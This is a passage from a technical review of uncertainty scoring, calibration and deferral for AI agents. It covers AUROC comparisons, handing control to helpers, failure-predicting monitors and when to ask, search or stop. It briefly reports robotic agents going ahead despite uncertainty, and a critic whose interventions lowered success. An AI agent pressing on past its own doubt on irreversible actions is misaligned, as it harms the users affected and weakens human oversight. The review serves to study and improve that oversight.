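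Oh and colleagues relate these rules to one another. If the uncertainty of a step is the negative logarithm of its probability, the product becomes a sum of uncertainties. That sum is at least as large as its largest term, which is at least as large as any weighted average of the terms. The researchers treat the simpler rules as lower bounds on a run's total uncertainty, which should also include ambiguity in the user's request and unpredictable replies from tools. But the inequalities hold within each run and don't determine which of two runs ranks higher.

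The choice of rule has a large effect on real runs. Bouchard and Chauhan computed the sequence probability of each turn for Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks. Averaging over turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, and using only the first turn gave 0.228. They also tried weights based on how far the run had drifted from the original request, adapted from a method called SAUP. Over the fifteen combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, the best of these weighted scores averaged an AUROC of 0.43, while the best simple rule, the sequence probability of the last turn, averaged 0.53.

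These weighted scores did not faithfully reproduce SAUP, which requires records of the agent's reasoning and, in one version, labels for the agent's situation at each step. Ma and colleagues report better results for SAUP on τ²-bench, with AUROCs from 0.512 to 0.833, but they tested different models. The rule therefore needs testing on the operator's own model and task.

### Asking the agent and repeating the run

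An operator can score the run as a whole instead of combining scores from its steps. One way is to show the model the transcript up to its final action and ask whether the run succeeded. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the probability the model gave to the answer "True" had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4, but only 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks.

Another way is to run the agent several more times on the same task and measure how well the runs agree. The researchers used three extra runs and compared either the sets of tools the agent used or the outcomes, as judged by a separate language model. For Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, comparing outcomes gave an AUROC of 0.868 and a prediction rejection ratio of 0.80, where 0 is random rejection and 1 is the oracle. The model succeeded on 74 per cent of these tasks, so if the ratio covers all rejection rates, the area under the accuracy-rejection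 curve is about 0.92. Using the per-token probability of the first turn as the score gave a ratio of −0.68, which would make the area about 0.59, well below the base success rate.

These figures are imprecise because they come from 50 tasks, of which the model failed 13. For a broader comparison, Bouchard and Chauhan took the best score in each family for every combination of model and benchmark, then averaged the AUROCs. The averages were 0.705 for agreement in actions, 0.691 for self-assessment and 0.628 for token probabilities. Picking the best score after seeing the results favours families with many scores. Token probabilities had twelve scores and self-assessment only two, so self-assessment's advantage over token probabilities is probably larger than these averages suggest.

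Agreement fails as a score when an agent repeats its mistakes. On τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95 per cent of pairs where both runs succeeded, but also in 40 per cent of pairs where both failed. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11 per cent of the telecom tasks, where the AUROC of outcome agreement fell to 0.34. The method also requires an environment that the operator can reset, such as a test database. It can't be used for actions like cancelling a real customer's booking, which an agent can't repeat four times to check for agreement.

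### Calibration at checkpoints

An agent can state the probability that the whole run will succeed, and update it as it goes, instead of combining scores for single steps. Lin and colleagues propose checking this estimate at several checkpoints in each run. They pool the estimates from all the runs, sort them into ten bands by stated probability and compute the expected calibration error, here the average gap between estimate and success rate across the bands.

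They applied this measure to the question-answering agent described earlier, whose estimates were too low at step one and too high at step six. The pooled error across all 954 steps in the 300 runs was 0.125. This figure doesn't show the change over the run, because estimates that are too low early on can cancel estimates that are too high later if they fall in the same band. A standard correction, fitted to all the steps together, reduced the pooled error to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

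The agent's average confidence estimate fell only slightly as its runs went on, from about 0.49 at step one to 0.45 at step six, even though the runs that continued were mostly those going badly. All 300 runs reached step one, and 66 per cent of them succeeded. Most were over after three steps, and only 15 reached step six, of which two succeeded.

The shrinking number of runs also makes calibration late in a run hard to measure. With two successes in 15 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 0.02 to 0.40. The stated probability of 0.45 is outside it, but a smaller error would have gone unnoticed. The problem is worse in long tasks. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of a fatal error, only about 24 of 300 runs reach step 50 without one.

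Small groups also inflate the calibration error, because chance differences between estimates and outcomes count as errors in either direction. Lin and colleagues simulated an agent that was perfectly calibrated at every step. Its worst calibration error at any one step was typically 2.2 times its pooled error, and the real agent's ratio was 2.3. The size of the errors at each step therefore gave no evidence of a change over the run. However, the average signed difference between estimate and outcome rose from −0.10 early in the runs to +0.29 late, and the late value was higher in all 5,000 resamples of the runs.

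An evaluator ranking finished runs should therefore rank an estimate of 0.5 after six steps below the same estimate after three. The final length of a run isn't available to a live monitor, but an evaluator can include it in the score once the run is finished. In this experiment, a simple model given only the final length and the position within the run had an AUROC of 0.645 over all the steps, compared with 0.591 for the agent's own estimates. Multiplying the agent's confidences in its separate steps gave 0.630, slightly better than its direct estimates.

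The agent used Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, and Lin and colleagues warn against applying the results to current frontier agents. Evaluations of any model still need to report calibration separately for early and late steps, because the set of runs still in progress changes in any task where some runs finish sooner than others.

### Trusting a result and stopping a run

A low confidence score on a finished run is a reason not to rely on its result, but it doesn't show that stopping the run earlier would have helped. Suppose two runs fail and both end with a confidence of 0.2. In one, the agent guessed a travel date that the customer would have supplied if asked. In the other, the booking system was down and nobody could have completed the task. Rejecting either run improves the curve by the same amount, although only the first could have succeeded.

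Some scores also rely on information available only after the run ends, such as the complete transcript or the outcomes of three further runs. Bouchard and Chauhan state that they tested whether scores predict success, not whether acting on them during a run improves the outcome.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that a score can help an agent choose actions even when it ranks finished runs no better than chance. At each step the agent sampled several possible actions and took the one with the lowest RUPA score. On Terminal-Bench-2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, this raised Gemma4-31B's success rate from 12.2 per cent with random choices to 21.3 per cent. RUPA also ranked that model's finished runs well, with an AUROC of 0.815. For GPT-OSS-120B, its AUROC on finished runs was 0.500, which is no better than chance, although so few of those runs succeeded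 that the figure is uncertain. Choosing actions by RUPA still raised that model's success rate from 7.9 to 20.2 per cent, a larger gain than Gemma4-31B's.

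## Handing over control during a run

An agent that chooses among its own proposals, as in the RUPA experiment, can do no better than the best of them. It can instead hand the decision to a helper, such as a person, a stronger model or a planning program. An evaluator has to run the agent and the helper together to find out whether the handover helped.

### Success plotted against deferral

When an agent can hand over control during a run, the counterpart of the accuracy-rejection curve plots task success, or average return, against the share of decisions the agent defers. Each point comes from a new set of runs at one threshold. Deferred decisions still count toward the average, with whatever result the helper achieves.

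For separate predictions, the two curves are closely related. If a classifier defers a share r of the items, the accuracy of the combined system is

(1 − r) · A(r) + r · H(r),

where A(r) is the retained accuracy and H(r) is the helper's accuracy on the deferred items. At r = 1 only the helper's overall accuracy is left. A doctor who reads 85 per cent of scans correctly therefore puts the right-hand end at 0.85, even if an accuracy-rejection curve for the same classifier ends at 1. No such formula holds for runs, but the right-hand end is still the helper's own performance when it makes every decision.

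The curve needs three baselines: never deferring, always deferring, and deferring at random at the same rate. The first two are the ends of the curve. For separate predictions, random deferral gives a straight line between them, but for runs the line can bend either way. Suppose a task has ten independent steps that must all be right, the agent gets each right with probability 0.9, and the helper never errs. Success is 35 per cent without the helper and 100 per cent with the helper alone. Deferring half the steps at random gives 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, which is below the midpoint of 67. Now suppose the agent's only fault is getting stuck in a loop, and one helper step at any time frees it. Deferring 15 per cent of 24 steps at random then includes at least one helper step in 98 per cent of runs. An evaluator therefore has to measure the random baseline by running it, not by interpolating between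 the ends.

### Deferring on doubt alone

Under the simplest rule, the agent hands over control whenever its uncertainty score is high. In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley used uncertainty estimates to detect when a policy trained by reinforcement learning was in an unfamiliar situation and to decide when another decision-maker should take over.

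*Robots That Ask for Help*, by Ren and colleagues (2023), is a well-known version for robots. It uses conformal prediction, which turns scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The developers take n past situations with known right actions and score each by one minus the probability that the model gave the right action. To include the right action at least 90 per cent of the time, they use the ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉th lowest score as the cutoff. With 99 past situations, this is the 90th lowest. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.15. It acts if only one action remains and asks for help if several do. Asked to bring "the cup", it might give the red cup 0.5, the blue cup 0.4 and a bowl 0.1. It would then ask, because both cups remain.

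The guarantee requires new situations to be exchangeable with the past ones, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Steps that depend on the agent's earlier actions generally break this condition. Lin and colleagues note that even when the guarantee holds at each step, the general bound for a whole run is only the sum of the steps' error rates. A run of ten steps, each with a 5 per cent error rate, could therefore fail up to half the time. The method also needs a score for every available action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

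*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) defers single steps from a small language model to a large one. At each step, the small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If the proposal's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the large model redoes the reasoning and chooses the action, and the small model resumes at the next step. The uncertainty scores use only the probabilities of the tokens in the proposed action, so they don't need repeated sampling.

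To choose among scores, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps from 100 runs in the simulated household ALFWorld. It labeled 1,555 sensible and the rest unhelpful, for example because the agent kept returning to the same room. Scores computed on the action had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, and the same scores computed on the reasoning had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.68. The researchers then used the logged runs to set the threshold so that it would trigger an average of five large-model calls per run.

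The live test used 400 ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The table gives success rates for the small model Qwen3-80B with each of two helpers. The uncertainty score was perplexity (the average negative log-probability per token).

| Policy | Helper: GPT-5.2 | Helper: Qwen3-480B |
|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Defer at random | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| Defer when perplexity is high | 80.8% | 79.0% |
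| Always defer | 78.3% | 79.3% |

Using perplexity to decide when to defer to a large model matched the large models' performance with far fewer calls to them. It took 1,447 calls to GPT-5.2, about 15 per cent of the 9,898 needed when GPT-5.2 ran alone. With Qwen3-480B as the large model, the run cost $15.40 in total, compared with $52.44 for using that model throughout.

Most of this gain, however, comes from having a helper at all. Random deferral closed 87 per cent of the gap to GPT-5.2 and 70 per cent of the gap to Qwen3-480B. Using perplexity to decide when to defer added 3 to 4 percentage points. With 400 tasks, the standard error of a difference between two independent success rates is about 3 points, so neither comparison is convincing alone. Random deferral may have done so well because an occasional action from another model can break loops.

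On MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes, the helper was harder to match. Deferring to GPT-5.2 based on perplexity raised Qwen3-80B's score from 85.5 to 95.0 per cent, but GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0. Random deferral and deferral by mean token entropy both reached 93.0, but random deferral used more calls.

The live results also differed from the logged ones. Perplexity had the lowest AUROC of the three action scores on the labelled steps but gave the best live results overall. The threshold was set for five calls per run but produced about 3.6. Piatrashyn and colleagues point out that the large model's actions change the small model's later uncertainty. That can't fully explain the shortfall, because random deferral, which ignores the scores, also fell short of five. The same number of calls can also cost different amounts. In ALFWorld the uncertainty score triggered calls mostly late in a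 run, when the prompt contains a long history, so the GPT-5.2 system cost $16.25 with perplexity and $14.15 with random deferral. For an operator who pays by the token, cost is therefore a more useful horizontal axis than the number of calls.

### Learning to defer

A rule based only on the agent's doubt takes no account of whether the helper would do better. The framework called learning to defer, which Lin and colleagues trace to Madras and colleagues in 2018, includes the helper's errors in the objective. Let f(x) be the system's own prediction, m(x) the helper's, ℓ the loss and c the cost of asking. The deferral rule r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. Training chooses f and r together to minimise the average of

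(1 − r(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) + r(x) · (ℓ(m(x), y) + c).

For each input, the best rule is to defer when the system's expected loss exceeds the helper's expected loss plus c, the penalty for asking. Suppose c is 0.05. On one input, such as the toss of a fair coin, the system and the helper would each be wrong half the time, so asking raises the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.55. On another, the system has an error rate of 0.30 and the helper 0.05, so asking lowers the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.10. The system should defer the second input and keep the first, even though it is less sure about the first.

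The rule for handing over control is hard to learn directly because the objective jumps wherever a decision flips, so developers train on a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common substitutes based on confidence can miss the best pair of predictor and rule, even with unlimited data. They proposed adding "defer" to the list of classes and training on the enlarged list.

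### Intervention advantage

For an agent, the comparison is between two futures. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the advantage of intervention i after a history h, meaning everything that has happened in the run so far, as

τᵢ(h) = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h).

Q is the expected utility of the rest of the run, including the penalty for any help. The failure risk describes only the second term.

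Two situations can carry the same risk of failure but differ in whether asking an expert helps. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.05 from utility. After each of two histories, the agent will fail with probability 0.4 if it continues without asking. In the first, it is about to choose between two files and the expert knows the right one, so asking cuts the risk to 0.1 and raises expected utility from 0.60 to 0.85. In the second, the agent has already submitted a form that may contain an error, and the expert can't change it, so asking leaves the risk at 0.4 and lowers expected utility from 0.60 to 0.55.

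Any rule that uses only the risk must treat the two histories alike. If they are equally common, always asking gains 0.10 on average, never asking gains 0, and asking only after the first history gains 0.125. Using only the risk therefore loses at least 0.025, which Zhang and colleagues call the abstraction loss of the score. Recalibration can't recover it, because both histories correctly have a risk of 0.4 and any correction would change both risks in the same way.

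Risk can still be a good guide in some tasks. Suppose each run has one point at which the agent can hand over, and the operator can help in only a fixed share of runs. The best choice is then to help in the runs with the largest gains. Ranking by risk does this at every deferral rate if and only if the gain never falls as risk rises. If one history has a higher risk but a smaller gain than another, then at some deferral rate the ranking selects the first and leaves out the second, and swapping them would improve the result.

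Chow's rule meets this condition because rejection has a fixed payoff. With a failure risk of p and a rejection cost of c, the gain from rejecting is p − c, which rises one for one with p. The same holds for a helper whose risk is a constant q. The gain is then p − q − c, and the agent should ask when p exceeds q + c. The condition fails when the helper struggles with the same cases as the agent. If the helper's risk is p², the gain before costs is p − p². This is 0.25 at a risk of 0.5 but 0.09 at a risk of 0.9, so the operator should help the less risky run first.

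### Measuring what help would have changed

An ordinary log shows what happened after an agent continued or handed over at a given point, but not both. To get both outcomes, Zhang and colleagues replayed a run to a chosen step and tried continuing, handing over and quitting from there. In ALFWorld, the agents were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they handed over to the simulator's built-in planner. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for handovers and steps.

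The researchers first trained a monitor to predict failure. It had an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of only 0.06, but it was a poor basis for choosing what to do. When its failure score was above 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46 per cent of cases and quitting in 48 per cent, and the two were mixed along the whole range. The average shortfall from the best option was 0.51. The researchers then trained the monitor to predict the utility of handing over, using the same inputs and learning method, and the shortfall dropped to 0.09.

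Training on the advantage itself did slightly worse, with a shortfall of 0.15. The advantage is about −0.05, the penalty for the handover, both when the run will succeed with or without help and when it will fail either way. The agent should quit only in the second case, so it can't decide when to quit from the advantage alone. Predicting both values separately gave the smallest shortfall, 0.07.

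A live test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4 as the helper, which took over for the rest of the run.

| Policy | Runs handed over | Success | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 24.0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40.0% | −0.391 |
| Monitor trained on failure | 48.0% | 37.3% | −0.146 |
| Monitor trained on the results of each option | 35.0% | 45.0% | 0.020 |

The last policy did better than the helper alone while handing over about a third of the runs, so a deferral curve can peak before its right-hand end. Zhang and colleagues did not test random deferral, but we can calculate the expected results of one version from the first two rows. Handing over randomly chosen runs at the start would give a success rate of 29.6 per cent at a handover rate of 35 per cent, and 31.7 per cent at a handover rate of 48 per cent. Both monitors did better than that, even though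 they also quit more than a quarter of the runs.

The utilities are less impressive, because quitting every run at the first decision scores −0.010, only 0.030 below the best policy. The researchers also say they can't tell how much of the gain comes from better handovers and how much from better quitting.

The benefit of the new training target depends on the helper. For mathematics problems and trivia questions that require several sources, the helper was the same model checking its own answer, and the new target reduced the shortfall by only 0.03 and 0.02 respectively. When the researchers replaced the self-check on the mathematics problems with the correct answer, the reduction grew to 0.13. Collecting the training data roughly doubles the cost of running the agent and requires an environment that developers can replay. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, trying only a quarter of the extra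 options, chosen where the predictions were least certain, kept 92 per cent of the gain.

### Accurate warnings that make matters worse

An intervention can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict failure from an agent's steps. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry or added a warning to the agent's context, without handing control to a stronger model.

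Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it disrupts. The change in the success rate is

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). An agent that rarely fails has much to lose and little to gain.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several sources, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64 per cent of the time alone and at most 38.5 per cent with the critic. GLM-4.7 succeeded 70.3 per cent of the time alone and no more often with the critic, while Qwen-3-8B fell from 57.0 per cent to 54.7 or lower. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 51 per cent of the time when steps were undone on the critic's signal, and 49 per cent when the same number were undone at random. The critic's timing was therefore slightly better than chance, but the interruptions themselves lowered the success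 rate by more than the better timing raised it. Even a perfect predictor that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added just 4 to 8 points across the three agents.

In ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B usually fails, the condition instead favoured intervening. A pilot of 50 tasks gave r = 0.12 and d = 0.56, for a threshold of 0.82, below the failure rate of 0.89. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best form of intervention raised success from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent. The agent succeeded on only about five tasks in the pilot, so the estimate of d is rough. Both rates also include chance differences between runs, so they don't isolate the effect of the intervention, although the formula still gives the correct net change. For example, if an agent succeeds at random 60 per cent of the time on every task, repeating the tasks would "rescue" 60 per cent of the failures and "disrupt"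 40 per cent of the successes, with no net change.

### How early a monitor can know

Help usually becomes less useful as an agent commits to a course of action, while evidence that it needs help accumulates. Suppose 40 of 100 runs will fail without help, and an expert could rescue 30 of them at the start. Count each rescue as 1 and subtract 0.05 for each question. If the agent can't yet tell which runs will fail and asks in all 100, the net value is 30 − 5 = 25. If it waits until it can identify all 40 failures, but only 10 are still recoverable, the net value is 10 − 2 = 8. Asking early is better here, even though the agent knows less. If all 30 runs could still be rescued later, waiting would be better, with a net value of 30 − 2 = 28.

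In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how early uncertainty scores can predict failure in long research tasks. Five open models searched the web to answer hard questions from three benchmarks, with up to 80 tool calls per run and eight runs per question. At the last step, the models' stated confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the five uncertainty scores exceeded 0.60, and at 90 per cent of the run all were still below 0.70. Combining the scores in a trained classifier did not help.

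Confidence halfway through a run was nearly useless for predicting failure. Flagging every run with confidence below 0.9 caught 96 per cent of the failures, but only 64 per cent of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62 per cent of all runs.

Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. Low confidence in a line that the agent later drops is weak evidence about the final answer. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 87 per cent of runs contained at least one detected switch. For one model on that benchmark, the AUROC on questions of medium difficulty rose from 0.54 just before the last switch to 0.82 five steps after it. Easy and hard questions showed similar rises. The explanation is plausible, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A live monitor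 also can't identify the last switch while the run is still in progress.

The weak early signal does not seem to come from the wording of the confidence question, though other wordings were tested on only one model. The main experiments asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, rather than whether the run would succeed. Two other versions asked about the final answer, and they showed the same late rise.

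Early warnings were better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work by typing commands. Halfway through a run, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.66, 0.72 and 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest that commands alter files and so commit the agent to its earlier choices, whereas a web search changes nothing. As this would predict, switches were less common on Terminal-Bench, occurring in 50 per cent of runs. If they are right, early signals are most informative in tasks where early help matters most, though three models on 89 tasks are limited evidence.

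A second model watching the run can also detect problems that the agent's own confidence doesn't reflect. When one read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches, its AUROC was 0.62 after a tenth of the run and 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence at both points. *Learn then Bet* (2026) also trains a monitor on complete runs, but the monitor sees only the run so far when it decides whether to intervene. The operator sets an error budget, which is how many false interventions they will tolerate to catch more failures.

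The high AUROC of Vasudev and colleagues' critic is weaker evidence of early warning than it looks, because the AUROC pools steps from all stages of the runs and the test set had only 21 tasks. Nearly all the harm the critic caused came from interventions at the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer.

For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low. They compared this with making the agent pause and reconsider whenever its confidence drops during a run. For similar numbers of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three benchmarks. Restarting works well for research tasks because an abandoned search does no damage, but it can't undo actions such as paying an invoice twice.

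### Asking, looking something up and stopping

An uncertain agent can often do several things other than continue, and any of them can be the best choice at the same risk of failure. The table shows an invented travel agent's options, with the best in each row in bold. Success scores 1 and failure −1, and the agent loses 0.05 for each question to the customer and 0.01 for each search.

| Situation | Risk if it continues | Continue | Ask the customer | Look it up | Stop |
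|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two flights fit the request | 0.5 | 0.00 | **0.85** | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| The agent doesn't know the baggage rule | 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.05 | **0.89** | 0.00 |
| The booking system is down all day | 1.0 | −1.00 | −1.05 | −1.01 | **0.00** |
| It has paid for the outbound flight, and the return may be full | 0.7 | **−0.40** | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.80 |

The first two rows have the same risk but different causes, which a single uncertainty score can't distinguish. A search can't reveal which flight the customer meant, and the customer probably doesn't know the airline's rules. Lin and colleagues argue more generally that an ambiguous request calls for a question, while a missing fact calls for retrieval or a better-informed helper.

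The last row shows the effect of partial work. Stopping would leave the customer with a ticket that may be useless, so the agent should continue even though its failure risk, 0.7, is higher than in the first two rows. Zhang and colleagues gave quitting a value of zero at every step, which is reasonable in a simulated kitchen. But for an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, stopping could be worse than finishing or never starting. A curve for such an agent has to score each stopped run by the state it leaves behind.

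Deciding to ask still leaves the choice of question. One method that Lin and colleagues describe picks the question q whose answer is expected to remove the most uncertainty about the user's intent θ,

H(θ | h) − E[H(θ | h, q, answer)],

where H is entropy. If the customer is equally likely to mean the morning or the evening flight, asking about the time removes one bit. Asking about the seat removes none of the doubt about the flight, however unsure the agent is about seats. Entropy doesn't measure what a mistake would cost, though. A bit of doubt between two nearly identical flights isn't worth a question, and a bit of doubt about which account to delete is.

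A useful uncertainty signal helps only if the agent acts on it. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues in which robotic agents tended to go ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do. One safeguard that doesn't rely on the agent's judgement is to bar it in advance from taking whole classes of irreversible action on its own, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment. This interrupts many harmless payments, but it lets a person step in before the money is sent, even when the agent is confidently wrong.
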